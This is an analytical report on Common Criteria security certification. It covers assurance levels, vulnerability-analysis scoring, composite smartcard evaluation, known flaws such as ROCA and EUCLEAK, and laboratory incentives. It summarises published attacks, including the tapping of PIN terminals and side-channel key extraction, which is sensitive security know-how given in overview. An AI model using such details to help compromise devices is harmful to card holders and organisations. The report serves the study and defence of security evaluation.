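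Defenders mainly replied that evaluations find real flaws. Mary Ann Davidson, Oracle's security chief, told the 2003 hearing that catching a single flaw more than paid for an evaluation. Chris Klaus of Internet Security Systems, a much smaller company, called the cost "extremely burdensome" and said that certification did not accurately predict a product's security. Smith agreed with Davidson that evaluation improves products, but doubted that vendors were getting enough for their money. Davidson's argument depends on how often evaluations catch flaws that the vendor would otherwise have shipped, and Route Fifty reported no figure from her on this.

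NIAP's own director, Janine Pedersen, later supported the critics, saying that evaluation by EAL had become "much more of a paperwork exercise than actually testing the product". She was promoting the replacement at the time, so she had a reason to criticize the old system, but she also had inside knowledge of it.

### Proofs that stop above the code

*Mind the Gap*, by Beckert, Bruns and Grebing, found that the paperwork problem persists even at EAL7, the highest assurance level. The vendor writes a formal model of the security policy, a formal specification of the functions and a formal high-level design, and proves that they correspond. But the standard does not require the vendor to prove that the program implements the design, or to derive the test cases formally from the models.

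Mondex, an electronic purse on a smartcard, earned the top level of the older European criteria, roughly comparable to EAL7. The certification involved pen-and-paper proofs about the specification but did not verify the source code. Researchers later rewrote the Mondex program and used a software tool to prove properties of the new code. One property was that when the card's log is full, the program stops with an error and leaves the card's records unchanged. That proof covered only one routine, and someone would still have to show that every event the card should log passes through it.

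Beckert and colleagues also cite DeLong and Rushby's argument that the "abstraction gap" between the evaluated documents and the actual product widens as the assurance level rises. Formal work is still useful because a proof can expose a contradiction in the security policy that no amount of testing would reveal. But a programmer's mistake in a correctly designed product can remain after every proof that EAL7 requires, and the laboratory then has to find it by testing or vulnerability analysis.

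In 2010, Beckert and colleagues found only three products at EAL6 or higher among more than a thousand. Laboratories also lacked a complete common method for evaluating products at the highest levels under version 3.1. According to EURO-MILS's *Technical Analysis of Available Assurance Techniques*, the evaluation methodology was sufficient for EAL5, needed extra guidance at EAL6 and had a gap at EAL7.

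### Which documents help find flaws

In 2007 nobody had the data to say whether the scheme demanded the right process. Shapiro complained that it had no feedback loop, so the best answer was "we have no idea". How evaluators use each document still gives a fair indication of the answer.

The most useful documents are those that someone compares with the running product. If a router accepts an outdated protocol, the evaluator notices because the Security Target (ST) says the router rejects it. A functional specification can also reveal such discrepancies if an engineer wrote it from the firmware. If a writer assembled it from datasheets, it describes what the product is for and gives the evaluator nothing precise to check. Evaluators test the setup guide whenever they follow it.

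Design documents and source code help an evaluator by suggesting where to attack. They are worth the expense when the evaluator has the time and skill to use them this way, rather than only confirming that they exist and agree with each other.

Without version records, nobody would know which firmware had passed. Delivery procedures and site security protect against tampering, but none of these measures would reveal an unintentional mistake in the login code.

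The hardest documents to justify are descriptions that a vendor produces after the product is finished, only because the assurance level requires them. Drawing up a modular design can help an engineer notice a mistake. But if an outside consultant writes it afterwards, the engineer may never read it, and the laboratory mostly checks one document against another. Paller's complaint applies well to these descriptions but poorly to the ST and the functional specification, because without those the evaluator would not know what counts as a failure.

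### Why the US scheme dropped the levels

NIAP responded by replacing the levels with Protection Profiles that prescribe the tests. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead*, a vendor's blog post, dates the change from October 2009 and attributes it to vendors who had only a narrow part of their products evaluated and then advertised a high level.

Pedersen gave other reasons in Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology* (around 2014). He said the levels were a "generic one-size-fits-all" for every technology, and two laboratories could reach very different results on the same product, depending on what they chose to measure. Evaluations also routinely took years.

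By then NIAP had not issued a certificate with an EAL for almost two years, yet agencies kept asking for one in their tenders. Pedersen warned them that they would either fail or end up with an old product. She said the new approach was faster, citing two Samsung Galaxy phones that NIAP had finished evaluating before they went on sale. Federal News Network called this the programme's only major success so far. The approach has since spread to most of what the US government buys for sensitive systems. *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025) reports 52 profiles and 81 evaluations in fiscal year 2024.

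The ND iTC's companion document defines three kinds of evaluation activity for network devices, and two of them still consist of reading documents. In one, the evaluator reads the ST's summary of how the product works, and in the other, the guidance. Each activity is now tied to a particular requirement, usually one that the laboratory also tests, as with the H40's lockout.

The change also partly answers Shapiro's complaint about secrecy, since the prescribed tests and the laboratory's report on them are public.

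### What the US gave up

According to Patel, exact conformance makes the products in a category comparable but gives up graded depth. Corsec says NIAP's profiles mostly require a set of assurance components similar to EAL1, plus the prescribed activities. *Protection Profile for QQQQ*, a Common Criteria template for US profiles, fits this description because it places the prescribed tests under the testing component that EAL1 uses. EAL1 requires neither a design description nor source code, so an evaluator who works only from such a profile would probably never see the code that contains Halden's forgotten maintenance account.

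The argument for keeping in-depth evaluation is that some products matter more than others. The laboratory atsec, which sells evaluations, made this point to the US Department of Commerce in its *Response to Request for Information published in the Federal Register* (2010). A flaw in an operating system, a smartcard or virtualization software can affect everything that runs on it, while a well-designed system can contain a flaw in one application. On that view, these underlying products deserve closer examination than the rest. The laboratory also warned, about security metrics in general, that people tend to focus on what is easy to measure and forget the harder things that matter more. Patel's account of thin testing suggests that prescribed tests can have the same problem.

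Corsec replies that the new evaluations are "different, not less". In its experience, the prescribed activities demanded more testing evidence than EAL2 and, in places, design information comparable to EAL4's. Corsec had a commercial reason to tell vendors that the new process was harder than it looked, but its point about testing is plausible because a profile's author can require a specific test for a specific danger, which an EAL cannot do.

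So a profile is probably better for catching mistakes its authors foresaw, while access to source code gives an evaluator a better chance of finding others. Schemes that still use the levels can require both by writing a profile that includes a high EAL, as Europe does for smartcard chips. A US agency that wants a particular router examined more closely can't request a higher level, and Patel advises paying separately for deeper adversarial testing in such cases.

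## How laboratories search for vulnerabilities, and what they have missed

Functional tests may not show whether an attacker could bypass the protections a product claims to have, for instance by sending a router a message that no requirement covers. Evaluators look for such weaknesses through vulnerability analysis, which has the code AVA_VAN in the standard and comes in five levels.

### Five levels of searching

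The levels differ in how the evaluator looks for weaknesses and in how capable an attacker the product must resist. The details are in an annex to Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the handbook that evaluators follow.

| Level | First required at | How the evaluator looks | Attack potential the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAN.1 | EAL1 | Searches public sources and notes anything suspicious during other work | Basic |
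| VAN.2 | EAL2 | Also checks the design documents for common types of weakness | Basic |
| VAN.3 | EAL4 | Follows up the parts of the evidence that look doubtful, including source code | Enhanced-basic |
| VAN.4 | EAL5 | Examines all the design evidence according to a plan | Moderate |
| VAN.5 | EAL6 | Same as VAN.4 | High |

At every level, the evaluator then runs penetration tests, attacking the product itself to test the suspected weaknesses. A vendor can also add a high VAN level to a lower EAL, as smartcard makers often do.

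For VAN.1 and VAN.2, evaluators need to know only what they could learn from security mailing lists and regular vulnerability bulletins. From VAN.3 upwards, the search also covers conference papers and university theses. Common weaknesses let an attacker bypass a security function, tamper with it or guess a password. Other common weaknesses allow *monitoring*, also called a side-channel attack, in which an attacker learns a secret from the product's timing, power use or electromagnetic radiation. These attacks matter most for smartcards because a thief can hold the card and measure it.

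A planned search could reveal the maintenance account that Halden's engineer left in the H40. The handbook suggests, for example, exercising every documented interface, seeing which code never runs, and inspecting that code for back doors. But this requires source code, which the H40's US evaluation did not include. According to Patel, profile-based evaluations require only a search of public sources and penetration tests based on the results, assuming an attacker with basic attack potential.

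### Scoring an attack

The evaluator calculates attack potential by adding up points for five factors. Suppose a malformed message to the H40's login service lets an attacker in without a password. An expert would need ten days to discover the flaw and build the attack, and would also need an interface description that Halden shares only under a non-disclosure agreement. The attacker can reach the router over the network at any time and needs only an ordinary computer.

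| Factor | Points | H40 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 | 2 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 0 |
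| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **11** |

The evaluator then compares the total with a second table:

| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-basic | VAN.1 and VAN.2 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | VAN.1 to VAN.3 |
| 20 to 24 | High | VAN.1 to VAN.4 |
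| 25 or more | Beyond high | All |

The attack scores 11 points, so the H40 fails at EAL4, and Halden has to fix the flaw to get the certificate. At EAL2 the router can still pass, even if the laboratory has shown that the attack works. Common Criteria calls such a flaw a residual vulnerability. If Halden had published the interface description on its website, the attack would score 8 points and the router would fail at every level.

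The handbook's own worked example is a system with numeric passwords of four to six digits. Users may not repeat a digit or choose a sequence such as 7654. In the worst case, a user picks only four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 combinations, minus 14 sequences, or 5,026. The system locks the terminal for an hour after six wrong guesses but resets the count every five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without triggering the lock.

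On average the attacker has to try half the combinations, 2,513, which takes about 42 hours. A layman could do this with no special equipment. Common Criteria gives the attack 1 point (the table seems to add another for easy access), so the system fails at every level. A functional test could have confirmed that each of these rules worked as described.

### What the search leaves out

Common Criteria says that the point values are "not mathematically proven", and schemes can adjust them for particular technologies. Evaluators can choose values between those in the table, and they often estimate how hard an attack would be to complete instead of carrying it out. The ratings are still evaluators' judgements, though the scale makes them easier to compare.

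Each factor also limits which attackers the evaluation considers. At the basic level, the product has to resist someone with little time, ordinary tools and public information. Patel points out that the products vendors seek to certify attract much more capable attackers. An intelligence service that wants to read a government's traffic can assign several experts to one router for a year. A flaw that only such a team could exploit does not make the router fail, even at VAN.5.

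The score also combines the effort of discovering an attack with the effort of using it. These can differ greatly, because the first attacker may need months while the next can download a finished tool. According to Common Criteria, an attacker with such a tool may need little expertise. A flaw that scored 20 points during the evaluation could therefore score much less after someone publishes the method.

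To search for known flaws, evaluators need to know what is inside the product. If Halden uses an outdated encryption library and does not mention it, the evaluator has no name to look up. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that hosts the country's certification body, tells evaluators to search for every component they can identify, including third-party ones. They must also report which databases they searched, and should list their search terms and why they dismissed any results. This lets the certifier check the search, but it does not help with components nobody has identified.

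Because the standard leaves the strength of cryptographic algorithms to other assessments, AVA_VAN does not cover weaknesses in their mathematics.

Patel's class E7 concerns buyers who hear "penetration testing" and imagine skilled attackers spending weeks on the product. A scheme can prescribe each step of a functional test, but for vulnerability analysis it can prescribe only a process of searching, forming hypotheses and testing them. There is "no work unit for finding an unknown flaw", so the depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. Patel acknowledges having less first-hand experience with this class than with any other, but the handbook supports the main point. It states that some weaknesses are found only through an evaluator's experience, in a way that another evaluator could not reproduce.

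### One chip under many certificates

Several companies usually contribute to a smartcard. One makes the chip and often supplies a cryptographic library with it, another writes the operating system, and a third may add the passport or identity card application. If every card evaluation began with the bare chip, laboratories would repeat the same expensive work hundreds of times.

*Composite evaluation* avoids this. One laboratory evaluates the chip, usually together with its library, and the chip gets its own certificate. The laboratory that evaluates the finished card accepts those results. It checks that the card's Security Target is consistent with the chip's and that the card's developer followed the chip maker's security instructions, and then tests the card as a whole. The evaluation of a passport application running on the card can likewise rely on the card's certificate.

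The arrangement makes sense because specialists examine the hardest component once and everyone else benefits. But if they miss a flaw, the later laboratories have little reason to look for it, and every product that uses the component will have the same flaw. How far the flaw spreads depends on which component contains it. Large card manufacturers such as Thales and IDEMIA usually write their own cryptographic libraries, so a flaw in the chip maker's library would not affect their cards even if they used the same chip.

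Five attacks show how this works in practice. The paper behind the research database, *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), traces four of them through the certificates, and *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) provides the figures for the fifth.

| Attack | Flawed component | Certificates involved |
|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | Infineon library that generates RSA keys | 16 linked directly, 119 more that refer to them |
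| TPM-Fail (2019) | STMicroelectronics security chip for computers | 6 |
| Minerva (2019) | Atmel library used in a smartcard | 2 named by the discoverers, 32 more that refer to the vulnerable firmware |
| Titan (2021) | NXP chip used in a Google login key | 11 named by the discoverers, 15 more that refer to the library |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | Infineon library that computes signatures | About 80 |

These figures count certificates, not cards. A reference to a flawed component also does not prove that a product is vulnerable, because the product may not use the flawed function. Janovsky and colleagues describe the products in the first four cases as certified at high assurance levels. The TPM-Fail chip, for instance, was certified at EAL4+.

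### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

In all five cases, an attacker could obtain a device's *private key*, the secret number it uses to sign messages or prove its identity. Anyone who has the key can impersonate the device's owner.

Infineon's library used a shortcut to generate RSA keys, which depend on large random prime numbers. The primes it produced were not random enough, so an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one without touching the card. University researchers discovered this by studying the keys that the chips produced, without needing Infineon's source code.

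According to Patel, the affected chips were certified as resistant to high attack potential. ROCA was probably hard for the evaluation process to catch. The weakness was in the mathematics of how the library chose its primes, not in RSA itself, and this is close to the area that AVA_VAN excludes. The keys also worked, so a functional test would have passed them.

Composite certification then made it harder to find out who was affected. In June 2017 an Austrian e-health provider sent an incident report to all EU member states. The report named two card products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. The Estonian government did not learn that its identity cards were vulnerable until early September, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could use them to vote online.

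Janovsky and colleagues later tried to reconstruct the connection from public certificates. Starting with the two products in the report, they found two Infineon chips and then more than a hundred certificates that referred to those chips. They did not find Estonia's certificate this way, because its cards used a different certified chip with the same library. They could find it only by starting from the library version, which required someone to realize that the products had the library in common. Two of Janovsky's coauthors, Petr Svenda and Vashek Matyas, had helped discover ROCA, so they knew the case unusually well.

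### Secrets that leak through timing and radiation

The other four attacks concern ECDSA, a widely used signature method. The device chooses a new secret number for every signature. If an attacker learns even a few bits of that number for enough signatures, they can calculate the private key, so the device must not reveal anything about the number while computing with it.

TPM-Fail found that some Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), chips that store keys for computers, took different amounts of time to sign depending on a secret number. It identified one Common Criteria certificate as affected, but Janovsky and colleagues found six by comparing firmware versions.

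Minerva exploited the same kind of leak in the Athena IDProtect smartcard. The Security Target for the underlying Atmel library described two sets of functions, "secure" and "fast", and the fast ones had no protection against this kind of measurement. The discoverers thought the card's developer had probably used the fast functions by mistake. If so, the card's composite evaluation missed an error it should have caught, because the library's certified Security Target was accurate and contained the information needed to prevent the flaw.

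In 2021 researchers at NinjaLab, a French security company, used electromagnetic radiation to recover a private key from the NXP chip in Google's Titan, a small device for logging in to online accounts. They needed about ten hours with the device and another six hours of computing. Because the Titan gives a tester little control over its calculations, they first practised on a programmable smartcard with similar technology. They used public certification reports to work out which other cards had related chips.

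### EUCLEAK and its 80 evaluations

Thomas Roche of NinjaLab used the same approach on the YubiKey 5, another popular login key, which contains an Infineon chip. He bought a programmable card with a similar chip, measured its radiation while it signed, and noticed that the duration of one step varied between runs. This surprised him in such a sensitive operation.

As a defence, Infineon's library multiplied the secret number by a random value before that step, so that the timing would reveal only the disguised number. But the random value was so small that Roche could try all the possibilities. To remedy this, Infineon made the value larger.

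An attacker needs to open the device, measure it for a few minutes and then run computations for up to a day. Roche estimated that the equipment costs about €10,000, excluding a more expensive oscilloscope that he used for the YubiKey but thought unnecessary. He demonstrated the full attack on the YubiKey and the programmable card, and found strong signs of the same flaw in two newer Infineon product lines. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied his conclusion that every version of the library was vulnerable. All YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than version 5.7 are affected, and owners cannot update the firmware.

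Roche estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the chips and the vulnerable part of the library went through about 80 evaluations, at VAN.4 for TPMs and VAN.5 for the rest. These evaluations did not reveal the flaw, and neither did nearly 30 maintenance reviews, which extend a certificate to a slightly changed product.

In Roche's list, many of the 80 evaluations of the library were for renewed certificates for the same chip or for closely related models. An evaluator who knows that colleagues have already passed a component will naturally concentrate on what has changed. The laboratories therefore made fewer than 80 fresh attempts to break the library, so their failure is less serious than the total of 80 might make it seem. For the same reason, 80 certificates for one library give buyers much less assurance than 80 independent examinations would.

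### What the laboratories can say in reply

Smartcard laboratories supplement the general handbook with a shared list of attack methods and a guide to scoring them, which they maintain with chip makers and certification bodies in a group called JHAS. When one laboratory learns of a new technique, the others can therefore start testing for it without waiting for a new edition of the standard. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) describes the scoring guide as the product of evaluation experience and industry input. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes a version for the EUCC. Its *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025) states that a second version replaced the April 2024 text in December 2025.

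The smartcard guide also scores discovering an attack separately from later using it, then adds the two scores. According to slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips, a card counts as resistant to high attack potential only if every successful attack on it scores at least 31 points, compared with 25 on the general scale.

The EU has a similar method for larger security hardware. In an example from GlobalPlatform (2025), an attacker briefly disturbs a device's voltage so that it accepts forged firmware. The attack scores 14 points for discovery and 14 for use, and the total of 28 rates the device's resistance as moderate.

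A shared list of attack methods works only for methods that one of its contributors already knows. This is a good defence of the laboratories for missing ROCA, which took new mathematical work. It is weaker for EUCLEAK, because evaluators had known for years that the timing of a calculation can reveal a secret, and TPM-Fail and Minerva had shown this for ECDSA signatures in 2019. The laboratories could also read the library's source code, while Roche had to work out its behaviour from outside. In the laboratories' favour, Roche believed he was the first to show such an attack on the particular algorithm involved, and earlier researchers had noted that people considered that algorithm safe.

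But Roche had more time than the laboratories. His project lasted two years with long pauses, and at one point he gave it up. No vendor would wait that long for a certificate, and no test with a deadline can guarantee finding every unknown flaw. On the general scale, an attack that takes an expert more than six months and requires specialised equipment scores at least 29 points, so it would not cause a product to fail even at VAN.5. Smartcard laboratories use different tables, so they might have scored EUCLEAK differently. Still, the case shows that evaluators can follow the rules correctly and pass a chip from which a determined researcher later extracts the key.

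Five prominent cases cannot show how often evaluations fail. Outsiders do not learn about flaws that evaluators found and vendors fixed before certification, because the ETRs are confidential. The cases also do not show that an uncertified chip would be safer. Roche strongly advised people to keep using the vulnerable devices rather than switch to products without a secure chip, because stealing a YubiKey's secret requires physical access and skill, and phishing requires neither.

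He still saw a role for the certification laboratories. When Infineon offered him a chip with the corrected library, he declined to test it because he could not easily have confirmed the fix without the source code. He left that to the laboratories, which have the code.

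## Who tests, who certifies and who pays

Commercial pressures partly determine how long a laboratory keeps looking for flaws. Halden chooses the laboratory that evaluates the H40, agrees a price with it and pays the bill. If the evaluator spends another month attacking the router, someone has to pay for it, and Halden gets its certificate later. The governments behind the Common Criteria knew about this conflict of interest and tried to limit it by supervising the laboratories.

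### The chain of supervision

A laboratory needs two approvals before it can evaluate the H40. First, an accreditation body checks it against ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, which covers matters such as staff competence, test methods, records and impartiality. Then the scheme licenses it and can add its own conditions. NIAP requires a laboratory to be based in the United States, to accept government oversight and to let government staff take part in selected evaluations.

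A separate standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 17065, which replaced Guide 65, requires them to be impartial and to have someone other than the evaluator decide whether to certify. One national accreditor may inspect both the laboratories and the certification body, as in a diagram of Malaysia's scheme by CyberSecurity Malaysia (2007). That agency runs the scheme and also owns a laboratory, which is listed as the evaluator on a Malaysian EAL2 certificate in sec-certs. The tester and certifier can therefore work for the same organization. In the EU, the certification body can also be a commercial company.

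Finally, the certification body reviews each evaluation. The four checks detect different things:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation of the laboratory | Unqualified staff, poor records, financial ties to a vendor | A competent laboratory that stops searching early |
| Accreditation of the certification body | Certifiers with a stake in the result, missing procedures | Reviewers who follow the procedures but ask easy questions |
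| Licence from the scheme | A laboratory without the right skills, or one that repeatedly submits poor reports | A flaw in a particular product |
| Review of each evaluation | An unsuitable Security Target, missing tests, verdicts that the evidence does not support | A flaw the evaluator never looked for |

Only the last check concerns the H40 itself, and the reviewers work from the laboratory's own record. A reviewer would notice the missing recording if the evaluator skipped the lockout test, but the report might not mention that the evaluator had a promising idea for attacking the login service and dropped it after an hour.

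A laboratory has much more room to be lenient in vulnerability analysis than in prescribed functional tests, and Patel expects a laboratory chosen by the vendor to feel commercial pressure there. Certification bodies also need staff to review the laboratories' work. In a press release about a 2006 US government audit, atsec listed a shrinking number of NIAP validators among the auditors' concerns.

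### What the vendor pays for

Certification prices are hard to establish. Patel's figure of hundreds of thousands of dollars comes from Janovsky and colleagues, who wrote "hundreds of thousands of dollars or more" and took it from earlier work. The two sources therefore provide only one estimate, and it does not refer to a particular scheme, year or assurance level. Janovsky and colleagues add that higher levels usually cost more, but Halden cannot work out from this what it would pay for EAL4 instead of EAL2.

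The laboratory's fee is only part of the cost. Patel notes that a failed test can mean paying for more testing and another round of review. Meanwhile, the vendor cannot make the sale that depends on the certificate, so it may care more about a laboratory's speed than its price.

Many vendors also pay consultants. Arnold (2006), in *Impacts of Third Party Consultants on Common Criteria Assurances*, reported that vendors frequently hired them, primarily to speed up evaluations, and that their work ranged from simple tasks to "turn-key" evaluations. Arnold was technical director of the Common Criteria laboratory at SAIC, a US contractor, so he saw their work from the evaluator's side. He thought they were usually beneficial because they reduced the number of problems in an evaluation and helped vendors resolve the rest faster.

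According to Patel, consultants write both Security Targets and setup guides, and at least one firm has specialized in such documents since 2001. A consultant who knows what evaluators expect can prevent several rounds of corrections. But some consultants write guides for products they have never set up, which helps explain the faulty steps that evaluators find.

### Why laboratories might compete to be lenient

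*Certification and Evaluation* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2009) begins its economic argument with George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which are which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but the owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the price falls towards $1,000 and almost all the cars on the market are lemons.

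A trustworthy certificate would solve this problem by letting the owner of a good car prove its quality. But if sellers can choose among several certifiers, they will prefer the one easiest to satisfy, and stricter certifiers will lose customers unless they relax their standards. Anderson and Fuloria call this a race to the bottom. They compare it to England's school-leaving exams, where competing companies sell the exams and schools enter their pupils for the ones they think are easiest.

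Vendors have not always chosen who tests their products. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) discusses the 1970 Ware Report, written by a US Defense Department task force on protecting classified information on shared computers. The task force wanted testers to act for the head of the agency responsible for operating the system. Under the Orange Book, the NSA did the testing itself, so the testers worked for the government whose secrets were at risk.

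Under the Common Criteria, evaluators work for a commercial laboratory that the vendor has hired. Murdoch and colleagues expect vendors to look for a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. They also report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business as a result. This is the most direct testimony for the claim that vendors favor less demanding laboratories, but Murdoch and colleagues do not name the laboratories that complained or say how much business they lost.

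The argument also depends on who suffers from a bad evaluation. Economists use the term *moral hazard* for the carelessness that can result when one party controls a risk and another suffers the harm. If a flaw in the H40 exposes a government's traffic, the agency suffers the damage, while the laboratory has already been paid. The agency has some power, since it belongs to the government that runs the scheme and can buy another router, but someone who pays by card in a shop has no say over the terminal.

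### Two PIN terminals and a paperclip

*Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) studied that situation in PIN entry devices, the keypads on which shoppers type their card's secret number. The researchers bought two of the most widely used models in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for less than $20 each. They took apart one device of each model and attacked the other.

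British banks had saved perhaps a dollar a card, across 70 million accounts, by issuing cards that could not handle encrypted PINs. During a payment, the terminal sent the PIN unencrypted to the card's chip, and the chip sent back a copy of the data on the card's magnetic strip. Anyone who tapped that connection could make a duplicate strip and use it with the PIN at a cash machine that still accepted strips.

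Both terminals had Visa's approval, which required them to meet at least one of four conditions:

- Defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal.
- Inserting a bug to steal PINs would cost more than $25,000.
- Inserting the bug would take more than ten hours.
- The terminal would detect the bug.

The Ingenico had also passed a Common Criteria evaluation against a Protection Profile from APACS, the British banks' trade association. That profile required the terminal to resist the addition of any device that taps PINs.

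The Ingenico had a switch to detect opening and a mesh of fine wires to detect drilling, and it protected its cryptographic keys fairly well. But it had a compartment at the back for optional expansion cards. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through a hole in the compartment's wall and reached the line that carried the PIN. A recorder would fit inside the compartment, out of customers' sight. For the Dione, they drilled a 0.8-millimetre hole in the back and inserted a needle. Attaching either tap took minutes with practice.

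The researchers repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight* and obtained a consenting journalist's card details and PIN without triggering the terminal's tamper detection. They said that neither terminal met any of Visa's four conditions and that the Ingenico clearly failed APACS's requirement.

Drimer and colleagues thought the laboratories were only partly to blame. An industry insider who had worked on a similar product told them that each module met or exceeded best practice, but nobody had told the designers how their module fitted into the whole system. The researchers also doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could meet the requirements. They proposed a thin circuit, which they had not built, that a criminal could slip into the card slot to bypass all the tamper protection. If they were right, a strict laboratory would have had to fail every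 terminal its clients brought in.

### What "evaluated" turned out to mean

In November 2007 the researchers sent a draft to Visa, APACS, the manufacturers and GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran Britain's Common Criteria scheme. They asked for the evaluation reports, and asked whether the terminals would lose their approval and the laboratories would lose their licences.

GCHQ replied that the Ingenico terminal was not certified under the Common Criteria. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it and given a secret report to APACS, which then approved the terminal. No certification body had reviewed the work, and GCHQ knew nothing about the device. Since the criteria are public, anyone can commission a private evaluation and call the product "Common Criteria evaluated". GCHQ said it would object only to a false claim that a product was "certified".

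APACS would not name the laboratory or even the country that had licensed it, so the researchers could not find out which certification body might discipline it. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective, said that tampering was harder than the paper suggested, and kept the terminals in use. It described the number of compromised terminals in Britain as minimal, although the researchers knew of two criminal cases in which defendants were accused of stealing eight-figure sums. Visa's senior vice-president for fraud management, Dunn (2008), wrote that the paper contained nothing new about the security of such devices and that it was unclear how much work the attacks required.

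APACS also said it knew of no credible evaluation process that made its reports public, but GCHQ had told the researchers that publication was a condition of international recognition. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because GCHQ's condition covers the certification report and not the evaluation technical report (ETR). The public had neither report for the Ingenico.

Even careful writers confuse "evaluated" with "certified". *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson's (2008) web summary of their own research, first lists the Ingenico device as certified under the Common Criteria system and corrects this further down. Patel simply calls it a certified device. The distinction also mattered in court, where banking experts cited a terminal's "certified" status in a case over disputed payments.

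The study is therefore weaker evidence against Common Criteria certification than its fame suggests. It shows what can happen when an industry body commissions an evaluation, keeps the report secret and answers to no certifier. A government reviewer might have asked about the compartment at the back or accepted the laboratory's word. The case does show that GCHQ let others use the Common Criteria name without the supervision meant to justify trust in it. Drimer and colleagues proposed that certification bodies register the name as a trademark and take legal action against anyone who uses it for an uncertified product.

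### What might keep laboratories honest

GCHQ's main reply to the race-to-the-bottom argument was that the certification body takes part in every certified evaluation. Britain had a single certification body, which saw the work of all the British laboratories. A certifier who reads reports from several laboratories can notice that one finds fewer problems than the rest, which an individual buyer could not do. The national accreditation service also audited the laboratories regularly, and schemes assess one another.

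A laboratory can also lose its licence, but the Cambridge critics wrote in 2008, 2009 and 2012 that they knew of no case. Drimer and colleagues suspected that agencies feared undermining confidence in the system or driving evaluation work abroad. GCHQ answered that they had no evidence of such a fear, that withdrawing a licence was a last resort, and that the absence of withdrawals could equally mean that milder measures worked. This last point is reasonable, because outsiders cannot tell whether laboratories behave well or regulators are timid without knowing how many warnings, rejected reports or quiet departures there have been.

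Anderson and Fuloria describe a case of timidity. In the late 1990s, the British and German governments objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, were insecure. The French wrote a Protection Profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government then had to accept the proposals or challenge a laboratory it had licensed, and it accepted them. Anderson and Fuloria take this account from Anderson's textbook. Anderson also co-wrote all three of the main critical papers, so the case against the laboratories comes largely from one group of researchers.

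The remaining restraint on a laboratory is its reputation. Common Criteria certificates can name the laboratory, so a notorious failure could embarrass it. But the agency that buys the H40 doesn't choose the laboratory, and Halden, which does, may care more about a reputation for speed. A laboratory's standing with the certifiers probably matters more, because certifiers who distrust its work can ask more questions and delay its clients' certificates. The laboratory that evaluated the Ingenico terminal had neither concern, since APACS kept its name secret and no certifier read its report.

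### Other ways to pay for testing

The Orange Book prevented vendors from choosing their laboratory, but it made certification slow. A vendor needed a government sponsor before NSA would examine its product, and the examination often took two to three years, so certified products lagged well behind the market. Government testing also did not guarantee a meaningful result. The National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) quotes a panelist on products certified at C2, one of the Orange Book's lower classes: "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't." Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons for moving to commercial laboratories.

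Where people other than the system's owner have to rely on a certificate, perhaps vendors should not be free to choose the laboratory or the level of certification. A certification scheme could assign the laboratory and still charge the vendor. Laboratories would then no longer win business by being lenient, and the government would pay little. However, vendors could no longer look for a better price or a laboratory that knows their products.

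Insurers have a stronger interest in strict tests because they pay when a product fails, but a strict tester is little help if the vendors decide what to test. Underwriters' Laboratories began in 1894 by testing products such as fire doors for the insurance industry. Its standard for high-security locks covered how long a lock resisted picking but not "bumping", in which a burglar inserts a specially cut key and taps it with a soft hammer. Anderson and Fuloria say that the lock makers had in effect written the standard.

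Anderson and Fuloria wanted plant owners to drive the certification of industrial control systems, since owners bear the losses from an attack and know their systems well. Shell had already agreed to push for one private company's certificate in its purchasing requirements. Private certification then covered only basic network protocols. ABB funded Fuloria's research. It makes control systems and had obtained two private certificates for one of its controllers.

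Drimer and colleagues made the most radical proposal: paying outsiders to find flaws after the evaluation. For products that the public has to rely on, anyone who responsibly disclosed a vulnerability would receive $10,000 for a product evaluated at EAL3 and $100,000 for one at EAL4. The certification body would pay, so a careless laboratory would cost its own regulator money. The researchers noted that more than 200 types of PIN terminal had been on sale in Europe and that theirs was the first open evaluation of any. Such a scheme would need a rule for residual vulnerabilities, such as the login flaw that could remain in the H40 at EAL2.

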